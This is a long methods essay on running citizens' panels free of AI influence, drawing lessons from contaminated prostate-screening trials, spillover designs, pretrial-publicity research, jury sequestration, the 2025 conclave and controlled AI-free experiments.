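Usual care often included the PSA test. The researchers expected 20 per cent of the control group to have it, and raised this to 38 per cent in 1998. In their surveys, the share was 40 per cent in the first year and 52 per cent in the sixth, while 85 per cent of the screening group complied. The control men broke no rules, since they were seeing their own doctors as usual, much as a panel member might ask a chatbot about something in the news. About 44 per cent of the men in both groups had had at least one PSA test before they joined, although from 1995 the trial turned away volunteers who had had more than one in the previous three years.

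Andriole and colleagues accepted that testing in the control group might have diluted a modest benefit. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because the screening group still had 22 per cent more diagnoses, and they thought better treatment in both groups might matter more.

The figure of 52 per cent depends on a narrow definition. A control man generally counted as tested only if he reported a PSA test in the past year as part of a routine check-up. A man tested eighteen months earlier, or because of a symptom, counted as untested. Shoag (2016), in *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial*, used the same surveys but counted tests of any kind. More than 80 per cent of the control men without repeated tests before the trial had at least one during it. Including earlier tests, close to 90 per cent of the whole control group had been tested. When both groups answered the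 same questionnaire, the control men reported more PSA tests in total than the screening group.

A rough calculation shows how much the definition matters. Suppose having the test cuts a man's risk of dying of prostate cancer by 30 per cent. If 85 per cent of the screening group and 52 per cent of the control group have it, the trial should find about 12 per cent fewer deaths in the screening group. If the control figure is 81 per cent, the trial should find only about 2 per cent fewer, which no trial of this size could detect. The calculation is crude, because one test in six years does less than a test every year. Organisers of an AI-free panel face the same choice when they decide whether to ask members about chatbot use last month, chatbot use ever, or any contact with AI text on the question.

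The diluted result affected policy. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended against routine PSA testing. It relied heavily on PLCO and a European trial, and took the PLCO figure to mean that about half of the control men had been tested at some point during the study. PSA testing in the United States then fell.

Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality*, tried to correct for this dilution. The European trial had found 21 per cent fewer deaths with screening, and its control group had much less testing than PLCO's. The researchers estimated how intensively each group had been screened, rather than classing it as screened or unscreened. They measured intensity as the average time by which screening brought diagnosis forward, relative to US diagnosis rates in 1986, just before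 PSA screening began. Each extra year of earlier diagnosis was associated with a 7 to 9 per cent lower risk of dying of prostate cancer, and on this measure the two trials' results were consistent. They estimated that PLCO's screening group had 27 to 32 per cent fewer deaths than it would have had without screening.

That estimate is less certain than a direct comparison, because it comes from a model and a single simple measure of screening. PLCO itself never found a clear benefit. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* gives the screening group's death rate in PLCO's last report, from 2019, as 0.93 times the control group's, with a range of 0.81 to 1.08. Tsodikov and colleagues could attempt the correction because they had records from before the test was common, a second trial with a cleaner control group, and dates of diagnosis for the men in both trials. Organisers of an AI-free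 panel will seldom have data as good.

### Correcting for members who did not follow their assignment

If some AI-free members use a chatbot, moving them into the assisted group and comparing people by what they did can bias the result. Another prostate trial shows the risk. In 2004, researchers in Quebec reported 62 per cent fewer deaths among screened men, but *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* notes that the benefit was no longer significant when the men were compared by random assignment. Men who accept screening may be more careful about their health in general. Panel members who consult a chatbot against the rules may also differ from the rest, for example by being less patient with long documents, and the comparison would mix those differences with the chatbot's effect.

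A method called the instrumental-variable correction keeps the random groups intact. It uses the assignment as an "instrument", a random event that changes who gets the treatment, and divides one difference by another:

effect of AI use = gap between the assigned groups / difference in the share who used AI

Suppose 90 per cent of members on the assisted panels use the adviser, and 30 per cent on the AI-free panels secretly use something equivalent. Support is 59 per cent on the assisted panels and 53 per cent on the AI-free ones, a gap of 6 points. The assignment changed whether 60 per cent of people used AI. If the whole gap came from them, using AI raised their support by 6 / 0.6, or 10 points.

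The 10 points apply only to those people. Members who would use a chatbot whatever the organisers told them contribute nothing to the estimate, and AI may influence them most.

Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007) tested a correction of this kind on published and simulated data in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*. The correction gave less biased results than comparing people as assigned or leaving out those who broke the rules. They recommend it where researchers can measure the contamination.

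The correction also needs several things to be true that nobody can fully check:

- The organisers assigned members at random, and the assignment made a substantial difference to who used AI. If use were 90 per cent on one side and 80 per cent on the other, an error of one point in the gap would become an error of ten points in the answer.
- Nobody did the opposite of what the organisers asked out of contrariness.
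- The assignment changed members' conclusions only by changing their AI use. This fails if people who know they are on the AI-free panel start to distrust any argument that sounds polished.
- One member's AI use did not affect anyone else.

Ambient exposure breaks the correction because the organisers don't count it. Suppose that, in each of the same two groups, AI-written news has moved half of the members who never used a chatbot as far as the adviser would have. AI has now influenced 95 per cent of the assisted members and 65 per cent of the AI-free ones, a difference of 30 percentage points, so the gap between the groups is 3 points. The organisers know only that 90 and 30 per cent used a chatbot, so they calculate 3 / 0.6 and report an effect of 5 points, when the true effect is 10. Their figure would look more trustworthy than the raw gap because it included a correction for contamination.

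Better questionnaires would help detect secret chatbot use, but Ruth, who reads the local paper and has never opened a chatbot, would still count as untreated. If AI had influenced everyone in both groups, the difference in use would be zero and the formula could not produce an estimate.

### One member can move a whole panel

The condition that one member's AI use affects nobody else is hopeless for a panel, whose members are meant to persuade each other.

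Almost any panel will include someone who uses AI. In the Pew survey, 51 per cent of American adults did not report using chatbots. If they are all non-users, the chance that 12 adults drawn at random include no user is 0.51 to the power of 12, or about 0.03 per cent.

How much a few chatbot users shrink the gap between panels depends on the discussion. Suppose 5 per cent of the AI-free panel's members consult a chatbot about the question, and it moves each of them by 10 points, as much as the adviser moves members of the other panel. If members then only drift towards the average opinion in the room, the discussion doesn't change the panel's average. Dilution is 5 per cent, and the gap between panels is 9.5 points instead of 10.

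Suppose instead that the chatbot supplies one good argument, and that everyone who hears it finds it as convincing as the person who brought it did. A single user is then enough to move the whole panel. A panel of 12 has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one user, so the average gap falls to 5.4 points. In an assembly of 99 people the chance is more than 99 per cent, and the gap almost disappears, even though 95 per cent of members kept the rules. Real discussions probably fall between these extremes, perhaps closer to the second on technical questions, where members have few arguments of their own.

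### Assigning whole panels

Because members talk, organisers can't give the adviser to six people on a panel of twelve and use the other six as a control group. They have to assign whole panels, which medical researchers call cluster randomisation. The cost is that twelve people who have deliberated together tell the researchers less than twelve strangers would. The number of members needed grows by

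1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of members on each panel, and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the variation in opinion that lies between panels. It is 0 if members of the same panel are no more alike than people on different panels, and 1 if every panel ends up unanimous.

In large groups, even a tiny correlation between members means a study needs many more people. Torgerson calculated that with groups of 100, the sample has to double at a correlation of 0.01 and quadruple at 0.03. Those values are plausible for patients who share a doctor, but they are probably much too low for people who spend weekends persuading each other. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, ten minutes of text chat brought the most extreme members of each group 0.37 to 0.56 points closer together on the seven-point scale.

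If ρ is 0.1, a 99-member assembly gives about as much information as nine people deciding separately, and even a million members would give no more information than ten people. Organisers therefore gain more from running many small panels. With panels of 12, the penalty is 2.1, and detecting a 10-point effect takes about 68 panels in each condition. If 40 per cent dilution has reduced the gap to 6 points, it takes about 190 in each condition, or 380 altogether. A government is unlikely to run 380 citizens' assemblies to test an adviser, but short online panels are a realistic alternative. Li and colleagues ran 391 groups, although each had only three members.

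Cluster trials can also be biased when people know their group before they agree to take part. Torgerson describes a trial of counselling to prevent heart disease in which nearly twice as many people joined the control group, and the people who accepted the counselling were already less likely to smoke. If an invitation letter mentions an AI-free panel, enthusiastic chatbot users may decline. Organisers should ask people to agree to join either kind of panel before telling them which one they are on.

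For reasons like these, Torgerson advises researchers to assign individuals wherever they can and to deal with moderate contamination by recruiting more people. Keogh-Brown and colleagues agree that assigning whole groups is not always the best solution, and in some of their simulations it led to at least as much bias as assigning individuals. Researchers have to assign whole panels to study the final vote, but not to study members' private opinions before the first discussion. Organisers could let a random half of the members use the adviser at home, then ask everyone for their opinion before bringing them together. This comparison would have no clustering penalty, but it would measure the adviser's effect on individuals, not on the panel's conclusion.

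### Varying the number of exposed members

Spillover is a problem for organisers who want to isolate the adviser's effect, but they can also measure it. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains an approach that Hudgens and Halloran set out in 2008. The approach assumes that people can influence others in their own group but not in other groups, which statisticians call partial interference. Researchers randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, such as none, a quarter or a half, and then randomly choose which members get the treatment. Economists call this share the group's saturation (a different sense from the ceiling on influence) and the method a randomised saturation design.

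The design separates two effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. Untreated people in partly treated groups differ from people in untreated groups only because others around them were treated, so comparing the two gives the spillover. Comparing treated with untreated people in the same group gives the extra effect of being treated oneself. Economists have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers and help with finding jobs, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026). *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) reports convincing evidence that a large programme to improve attendance also affected people who did not receive it.

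Researchers could study lapses in an AI-free panel by causing some deliberately. Suppose they recruit 1,440 people and divide them at random into 120 panels of 12. Forty panels have no exposed members, 40 have three, and 40 have six. Each exposed member spends half an hour alone discussing the panel's question with a popular chatbot, while the others discuss holidays with it, so that nobody can tell who was exposed. All the panels then deliberate without AI. Everyone rates the proposal from 0 to 100 at the start and at the end. The results might look like this.

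| Exposed members | Panels | Average change, unexposed members | Average change, exposed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 40 | 0 points | – |
| 3 of 12 | 40 | 3 points | 8 points |
| 6 of 12 | 40 | 5 points | 9 points |

In these invented results, six exposed members move the other six by 5 points, though those six never discussed the question with the chatbot. The exposed members move by 9 points compared with people on the unexposed panels. A researcher who looked only at the panels with six exposed members would see a difference of 4 points between exposed and unexposed members and might take that for the chatbot's whole effect.

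An organiser can also use these numbers to decide how many lapses to allow. If three lapses shift the rest of a panel by 3 points, an organiser who can tolerate a shift of 1 point can allow about one lapse. If the shift had been as large with one exposed member as with six, the argument itself would be spreading through the panel, and the organiser could not allow any.

The experiment would be only just large enough. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points and ρ is 0.1, the margin of error on each spillover figure is about 4 points, so the 3-point spillover could be due to chance, while the 5-point one probably isn't. Researchers can do this calculation properly beforehand with the methods in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020). They can also analyse all the panels together. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*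 (2026) develops tests for the whole curve of spillover as the exposed share rises, which suits an organiser who wants to know whether the first lapse matters more than the sixth.

*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that researchers can estimate spillover without fixed shares, as long as every possible combination of treated and untreated people has some chance of occurring. Tossing a coin for each member would meet this condition, but only about one in 4,000 panels of 12 would then have no exposed members. Without those panels, researchers could not measure the effect of the first lapse.

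Partial interference also has to hold, meaning that members of different panels must not swap arguments. This would be hard to guarantee in a small town or on a shared online forum. The design also doesn't make anyone unexposed in the stricter sense, because even members of the 40 panels without a lapse have been reading the news and using their own chatbots for years. If the chatbot's arguments had already reached everyone that way before the experiment, discussing them for half an hour would change nobody's mind, and all 120 panels would finish alike.

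## What pretrial publicity research shows about exposure before selection

Courts have the same difficulty whenever a case has been in the news, because some potential jurors will already have a view of the defendant. Judges have spent decades deciding when such people may serve, and psychologists have tested whether the usual remedies work.

### What the law asks of a juror

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Between December 1954 and March 1955, someone murdered six people around Evansville, Indiana. Police and the local prosecutor announced that a man named Irvin had confessed to all six killings. A judge moved the trial to the next county, but newspapers carrying the story reached about 95 per cent of homes there. Of 430 people called for the jury, the judge excused 268 because they had fixed opinions about Irvin's guilt. Eight of the 12 who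 served thought Irvin was guilty before they heard any evidence, though each said they could be fair. The jury convicted Irvin, and he received a death sentence.

The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, but it did not require jurors to know nothing about the case. The Court reasoned that nearly everyone well qualified to serve would have some impression of an important case, so a rule against preconceived notions would be "an impossible standard". A juror need only be able to "lay aside his impression or opinion" and decide on the evidence presented in court.

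The Court doubted that Irvin's jurors could set aside their opinions. It accepted that they were sincere, but gave their assurances of fairness little weight because so many people had admitted prejudice, and because people feel pressure to say publicly that they are fair. Almost 90 per cent of the prospective jurors asked had some opinion about Irvin's guilt. The Court therefore treated the opinions across the whole jury pool as evidence about the twelve who were chosen.

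In Sheppard v. Maxwell (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled a murder trial unfair without requiring proof that publicity had changed any juror's mind. Throughout the trial, reporters had published incriminating claims that nobody introduced as evidence, and at least some of these reached the jurors. The judge had said that no one could restrict the coverage.

Skilling v. United States (2010) shows how much exposure the standard allows. Jeffrey Skilling had been chief executive of Enron, an energy company whose collapse in 2001 hurt many people in its home city, Houston, where he was tried. The jury convicted him on 19 counts and acquitted him on 9 (U.S. Supreme Court, 2010). An appeals court had presumed that the heavy, hostile coverage prejudiced the jury. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing the size of Houston, the nature of the news stories, the time between the collapse and the trial,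 and the acquittals (UNC School of Government, *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that impartiality "does not require ignorance" (RCFP, *Supreme Court rules that Enron exec got fair trial*).

Courts tolerate jurors' exposure to pretrial publicity but try to exclude its influence. Judges can't observe influence any better than panel organisers can, so they rely on questioning jurors, instructing them and letting time pass. Researchers have tested all three methods.

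### The size of the effect

In a typical experiment, some people read hostile news stories about a defendant and others read neutral ones. Everyone then sees the same summary or recording of a trial and gives a verdict. A 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues combined 44 such tests, with 5,755 participants in total. Hostile coverage made guilty verdicts more likely, with an average correlation of about 0.16. If half of all participants voted to convict, a correlation of that size would mean that about 58 per cent of those who saw the hostile coverage did so, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

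*False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 meta-analysis of 45 publications by Hoetger and colleagues. Hostile coverage modestly raised guilty verdicts from both individuals and whole juries, while favourable coverage lowered guilty verdicts only from individuals. The effects were stronger when people had seen more coverage, and when they had seen it less than a week before the trial. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a Purdue University thesis that analysed 98 effects, found that their size also depended on whether the case was real and whether the study was published. An average based only on published experiments may therefore be misleading.

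Judges have often dismissed these experiments as artificial, an objection Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014) set out to answer in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* The study followed the trial of three New York police officers over the shooting of Sean Bell, who died when police fired 50 shots at his car. Over ten weeks, 115 people from the New York area and 156 from Boston took part in six online sessions that presented the testimony as the real trial unfolded. In New York, 85 per cent already knew the case, and the researchers classified people by the slant of the coverage they had absorbed. In Boston only 5 per cent knew it, so the researchers gave participants five or ten slanted articles two weeks before the trial.

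| Sample | Guilty on at least one count, after coverage favouring the prosecution | After coverage favouring the defence |
|---|---|---|
| New York, exposed through ordinary news | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Boston, given articles by the researchers | 62.8% | 40% |

Daftary-Kapur and Penrod found no significant difference between the cities and concluded that laboratory results apply to ordinary exposure. But the samples were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. New Yorkers also chose their own news, and someone who already distrusted the police may have read more articles against the officers, so the 32-point gap in New York probably reflects both the coverage and readers' existing views. A comparison of heavy and light AI users would have the same weakness. The 23-point gap in Boston is better evidence of influence, because the researchers decided who read what.

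Records of real trials look different. Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar interviewed in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, studied all federal murder trials over three years. Conviction rates were the same in heavily publicised cases and cases with no publicity, and highest in cases with a little publicity. But publicity was not randomly assigned. Well-known defendants may have had better lawyers or weaker cases against them, and judges may have chosen their juries more carefully. Publicity could therefore have affected verdicts even though the rates were equal, just as steering could go unnoticed when two panels reach similar conclusions.

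Bruschke also points out that laboratory delays last weeks at most, whereas defendants often wait six months to two years for trial. In one study Bruschke cites, people read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one person remembered the name. This is weaker evidence that publicity's influence fades than it seems, since someone can forget a name and still have the impression that the man was dangerous.

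Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues (2016) note in *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects* that roughly equal numbers of studies show an effect, no effect and mixed results. A small real effect would produce much the same pattern. If the true correlation is 0.16, a study with 100 participants has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

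### Asking people whether they can be fair

Before a trial, American lawyers and judges question prospective jurors in a process called voir dire. If someone admits to having read about the case, the judge will often ask whether they can put it aside. *Pretrial Publicity’s Effects on Jurors’ and Judges’ Decisions* (2024) concludes that many jurors believe they can and many judges believe they can help, but that both are typically wrong. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements seemed similarly unaware that a chatbot had persuaded them.

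People may answer more frankly when they are not asked to vouch for their own impartiality. In the Irvin case, several prospective jurors admitted that if they were on trial, they would not want a juror with their own opinions. Panel organisers could similarly ask members whether they would trust a panel whose members had all used AI on the question as much as they had. Nobody seems to have tested whether the answers would predict anything.

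Judges could also ask prospective jurors what they have read. The law review comment *Twitter Taint* discusses this kind of questioning now that jurors use social media, including in the Boston Marathon bomber's case. The Supreme Court ruled in that case in 2022 that the judge did not have to ask every juror about the content of the coverage they had seen. For research, jurors' answers to these questions are far more useful than their promises to be fair, because other people can check the answers against the coverage.

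### Instructions, delay and a different county

*Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias* (Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, 1990) is the best-known test of the other remedies. Its mock jurors were 617 adults from real jury lists and 14 students. Some saw factual publicity, which incriminated the defendant, and some saw emotional publicity, which contained nothing incriminating but was likely to arouse anger or similar feelings.

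Judges' instructions to ignore the publicity did not reduce the effect of either kind. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod's participants received New York's standard warnings after every session, and their verdicts still followed the coverage. Explaining bias to people may not help either. In *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022), students watched an educational video about implicit bias, but those who had seen publicity about the defendant were still more likely to convict. Telling panel members to disregard anything they have learned from a chatbot will therefore probably have little effect.

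Kramer and colleagues found that a gap of several days between the publicity and the trial was an effective remedy for factual publicity but not for emotional publicity. By contrast, in the experiment on American party politics, warm feelings produced by a chatbot faded within a week. The meta-analyses disagree about delay, with the 1999 one finding larger effects in studies with longer delays. Each compared studies that also differed in other ways, so neither can settle whether delay reduces the effect. In New York, the influence of coverage was still visible 14 months after the shooting, but newspapers had continued to cover the case, so those months were not a washout period. Nor would a year without chatbots be one for a panel member who kept reading the news.

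Kramer and colleagues thought the most effective remedies were probably moving the trial or bringing in jurors from elsewhere, although these are the most expensive. Their experiment tested neither, but the Bell case shows why they should work, since 85 per cent of the New Yorkers knew about the shooting, compared with 5 per cent of the Bostonians. The distance has to be large enough to escape the local coverage. Irvin's trial moved only one county, into the area served by the same newspapers. Courts seldom use the remedy even in death penalty cases, where coverage tends to be highly negative, according to Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*.

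### What discussion does to the bias

Kramer and colleagues found that deliberation strengthened the bias from publicity, although courts often assume that jurors will correct each other. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, explain that group discussion may not average out individual biases unless opposite biases are spread evenly across the jury. Publicity usually pushes everyone the same way. Curley, Munro and Dror also describe experiments in which jurors came to favour one side early and then interpreted later evidence as supporting it. Hostile publicity gives jurors an early preference, so it can change how they interpret evidence throughout the trial.

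In one experiment that Curley and colleagues cite, earlier bias affected verdicts when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it clearly favoured the prosecution. Organisers usually convene a panel because the evidence does not settle the question, so members' earlier impressions may well affect their conclusions.

Mixing people with different exposure can spread bias or reduce it. In a 2017 study by Ruva and Guenther, which Palo Alto University summarises, 648 people deliberated in 126 mock juries. Jurors who had read only irrelevant stories picked up bias from those who had read about the case, but juries whose members had seen different publicity could also end up less biased than uniform ones. *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity Reduces or Eliminates Mock-Juror Bias*, by Ruva, Dickman and Mayes, found that individuals who read stories both for and against a defendant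 also showed less bias, or none. If chatbots mostly agreed with their users, a politically mixed panel might benefit in the same way, but if they lean in one direction on the panel's question, no opposing influence from chatbots would offset that lean.

Group verdicts can also make bias look smaller or larger than it is. In a later study by Ruva and Coy, juries considered the case of a babysitter accused of killing a baby. Those that had read only stories hostile to the defendant convicted 38 per cent of the time, and those that had read only stories hostile to the prosecution always acquitted, the University of South Florida reports. Juries in such studies tend to become more lenient as they talk, so a jury can acquit even though several members arrived inclined to convict. Someone who saw only the 62 per cent of juries that didn't convict might think the hostile stories had little effect.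 A panel's final vote can misrepresent its members' bias in the same way, which is another reason to record their private opinions before they first meet.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pretrial publicity is about one case, whereas a panel member's contact with AI may be about anything. The closest legal parallel is general publicity, which covers a type of crime rather than a particular defendant. *Effects of General Pretrial Publicity on Juror Decisions* (Kovera, 2002) reports two studies of how the influence of general publicity depends on people's gender, their attitudes and the slant of the coverage. Researchers studying general publicity still know which coverage to look at, but nobody could say in advance which of a member's conversations with AI about work, health or school might shape their view of facial recognition.

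Lawyers can usually tell from the news stories that pretrial publicity favours the prosecution, and researchers know to look for extra guilty verdicts. AI's influence on a panel is harder to predict. Organisers can put the panel's question to popular chatbots, but they will see only the current answers, and members may have used older versions.

Pretrial publicity also leaves a public record. Irvin's lawyers attached 46 exhibits to one motion, many of them newspaper stories, and the judges could read them years later. No archive contains all the AI text that a panel has seen. For direct use, though, organisers may have better evidence than courts, because a member's chat history, if they agree to share it, contains the exact words a chatbot gave them. A newspaper archive shows only what people could have read. Chat histories don't include ambient exposure, so the record of it is poor.

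This also affects what members can report. Most New Yorkers in the Bell study knew they had heard of the case, but Ruth, the invented reader of a local paper, doesn't know that AI wrote some of the paper.

The legal standard also depends on jurors deciding only on the evidence presented in court, which lets a judge tell them which facts to ignore. Members of a citizens' assembly have no such limit, because they are supposed to draw on their own experience and values. A juror can try to ignore a newspaper's claim that the defendant confessed, but it is unclear what it would mean for an assembly member to ignore a habit of reasoning learned from an AI tutor.

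Moving the trial to another city looks like the strongest remedy for pretrial publicity, but it is the hardest to copy for AI influence. AI-written text has no equivalent of Boston, a city with a similar population where only 5 per cent had been exposed. Organisers can partly make up for this by choosing a new local issue, such as the route of a bypass that the council announced last week, because few members will have discussed it with a chatbot or read an AI-written article about it. Members would still bring general habits they picked up from AI, and the result might not apply to facial recognition or abortion, on which people have had years to absorb AI's arguments.

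Organisers can apply the lesson from Irvin about looking at the whole pool even without an unexposed district. A two-stage lottery produces many more volunteers than seats, and organisers can ask all of them for their opinion on the question, their reasons and their contact with AI on the subject. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 99 seats, and 200 of them give the same argument in nearly the same words as the leading chatbots do. They may have thought of it independently, or read it somewhere before chatbots existed. Even so, it would be unwise to seat 99 of them as an AI-free panel just because each had promised to set AI aside.

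## Isolating a panel while it deliberates

Questioning volunteers can reveal what they heard about an issue before the panel began. To control what jurors hear during a trial, a judge can take the more drastic step of sequestering them, which means keeping them together, usually in a hotel, until they reach a verdict.

### How courts sequester a jury

Court staff watch sequestered jurors to stop them from following the news and to keep reporters and others away. Hannaford-Agor's checklist for courts, in *Court Security Includes Jurors*, includes restricting televisions, telephones and newspapers, and setting policies on family visits, religious services and medical emergencies. Under partial sequestration, jurors stay together during the trial day but sleep at home.

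Judges seldom order either. In *Jury Sequestration* (2011), the law professor Jeff Welty could not recall any sequestered jury in North Carolina. He was puzzled by a 2008 survey that reported sequestration in 24 per cent of all trials, and suspected that it had defined the term very broadly. Defendants have no federal constitutional right to a sequestered jury, according to the UNC School of Government.

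Sequestration is rare partly because it is expensive. Welty cites an estimate of $360,000 for the jury in the Florida murder trial of Casey Anthony, and nearly $3 million for the one that tried O.J. Simpson in Los Angeles. Jurors also dislike it, and the Simpson jury revolted against the restrictions.

For years, New York was the only state that required deliberating juries to be sequestered in every criminal case. According to *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), a report by the state's court system, this disrupted thousands of lives and cost millions of dollars a year. In 1995 the legislature let judges send jurors home overnight in all but the most serious cases, as an experiment. By April 1999 the change had spared more than 14,000 people from sequestration and saved nearly $3.5 million, about $250 per person. In 2001 the legislature extended this discretion to all criminal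 cases.

Lippman's *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* breaks down the first $1.85 million saved by letting jurors go home into about $1.4 million for security, $412,000 for lodging and $35,000 for meals. Critics had predicted more mistrials, but no increase followed. This is only partly reassuring, because the mistrial count would not include a case where a juror read about the trial at home and nobody found out.

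### What jurors look up

Almost all juries now go home with an instruction not to research the case. Cheryl Thomas of University College London (UCL) has asked real jurors in England whether they obey, and in her first study 668 jurors answered questions after their verdicts. According to Luft in *MoJ report*, 12 per cent of those in high-profile cases and 5 per cent in standard cases admitted looking for reports online during the trial. The shares who had seen online reports were higher, at 26 and 13 per cent, which means that many jurors came across coverage without searching for it.

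Thomas's second study covered 239 jurors, according to the Law Gazette. Six per cent had looked up legal terms used in the case, 1 per cent had looked up the parties, and 1 per cent had viewed the crime scene on a site such as Google Earth (*Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rules on internet use*, 2013). Altogether, 8 per cent had used the internet in a legally problematic way, according to UCL's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials*. That is only about 19 people, and others may not have admitted it.

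Some jurors misunderstood the rule. Sixteen per cent thought they could not use the internet at all, even for email, 5 per cent thought there was no restriction, and 2 per cent thought they could research the case as long as it did not influence their judgement. Courts apply that last standard to publicity before a trial, not to jurors' own research. Organisers also cannot count on members to report each other, since a quarter of the jurors would have felt uncomfortable reporting another juror's misuse of the internet.

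Both studies date from before chatbots were common. In June 2026, a prospective juror in a Georgia murder trial asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others waiting to be questioned, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). The judge held the person in contempt, released the whole group and moved the trial to November. On the same day, a judge in Los Angeles ended a civil trial because a juror had researched the case online and told other jurors about it, as Curcio (2026) reports in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*.

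Courts have been slow to mention AI in jury instructions. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, was last revised in March 2025. It names seven social media platforms and bans "searching the Internet, or using other reference materials", but does not mention chatbots. A lawyer would say the ban covers them, but a juror who asks a chatbot to explain "negligence" may not think of it as research. Similarly, the 6 per cent who looked up legal terms may have thought they were being conscientious.

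For this reason, the National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) urges lawyers to request instructions that prohibit generative AI by name. It reports no known civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, but says such use has probably gone undetected. To prove it, a court would have to find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what the chatbot answered and how that affected the deliberations.

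### The conclave of 2025

The strictest isolation in regular use is that of the conclave, where Catholic cardinals elect a pope. In May 2025, 133 cardinals met in the Sistine Chapel and chose Leo XIV on the fourth ballot, on the second day. The church's rules forbid the electors to make calls, exchange letters or messages with outsiders, read newspapers, or follow radio or television until the election is over, except for grave and urgent reasons. The cardinals handed in their phones, technicians searched for hidden devices, and the Vatican switched off its mobile phone signal.

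A chatbot could hardly have reached a cardinal during those two days. But Pope Francis had died more than two weeks earlier, and the cardinals had met daily since then to discuss the state of the church and the qualities it needed in a pope. They still had their phones during that time, so they could read press coverage of each candidate or ask a chatbot for its opinion. The church accepts this because it is trying to keep the vote secret and free from outside pressure, and it wants electors who arrive well informed.

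Citizens on a panel would also be harder to lock in than cardinals, who have no young children at home and have accepted the possibility of a conclave as part of their office.

### How experimenters keep a group free of AI

Researchers who compare people with and without AI have to enforce a ban too, usually for an hour or less. The most careful recent example is Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. More than 80 per cent of students at the college used AI. Sessions ran in two computer rooms at once, and for each time slot the researchers chose at random which room could use AI.

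In both rooms, students put their phones away and worked behind privacy dividers. Two supervisors per room recorded rule-breaking on a seating chart, and the software regularly captured each student's text to detect large blocks that appeared suddenly. A later questionnaire asked which tools students had used. About 70 per cent of the students allowed to use AI did so, and almost none of the others did. The researchers had advertised the experiment as "a study on learning", so nobody could sign up or stay away because of AI.

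Even here the checks had gaps. The students without AI had a Google tab open, and Google can place an AI summary above its results. A supervisor watching a screen from across the room could easily miss one, and a student might not count reading it as using AI. In the closed-book test that followed, students from the AI room broke the rules more often than the others, by 5.6 percentage points according to the supervisors and 9.6 according to the students' reports, so the supervisors evidently missed some violations. The students' reports were also incomplete. ChatGPT logs showed that 29 per cent of students in the AI room had asked for help with drafting, but only 17 per cent said so.

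Researchers running an online experiment can't take away participants' phones. For *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) recruited 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write product pitches, half of them without AI. Their web page ran only in full screen, blocked switching tabs and pasting from outside, and saved the text every five seconds. They discarded the work of people who were inactive for too long, and later removed sessions in which someone wrote with suspicious confidence, hardly pausing or deleting anything. That last check should catch a person copying a chatbot's text from a phone, but it can't catch someone who reads the chatbot's argument and puts it in their own words, as a panel member who cheated probably would.

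Stating a ban without such barriers does little to enforce it. For example, the Prolific workers whose ChatGPT histories showed that they had broken a clear ban all received their pay.

### Four levels of isolation

Organisers of an AI-free panel can borrow from all of these. They could ask members to promise not to use AI, or meet in a locked-down venue where members have no devices of their own. A residential panel would keep members together day and night. The most demanding version adds a washout before members arrive. The table shows how each level affects the five routes by which AI can influence a panel.

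| Route | Promise | Locked-down venue | Residential panel | Residential panel after washout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret use during the panel | Reduced | Closed in sessions, open at home | Closed, except for smuggled devices | Closed, except for smuggled devices |
| Earlier direct use | Open | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Ambient exposure | Open | Closed in sessions only | Closed from arrival | Closed from arrival, slightly reduced before |
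| Materials | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Influence between members | Open | Open | Limited to what members bring with them | Limited, and they bring less |

No level of isolation rules out AI influence through the materials a panel receives. Isolation makes this route more important, because people who can't look anything up depend entirely on the briefing papers and experts the organisers provide.

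Asking members to promise not to use AI takes little effort. Organisers should put the promise in writing, name chatbots and AI search summaries, and say what members may still do, such as answer email. Every juror in Thomas's second study who had received written directions found them helpful. To check compliance, organisers can send an anonymous questionnaire at the end and invite members to share their chat histories, though these won't include questions asked on a spouse's account. If 8 per cent of members break the promise, the same share as among Thomas's jurors, a panel of 12 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one who does. Panel members might break it more often, because the jurors were under a court order.

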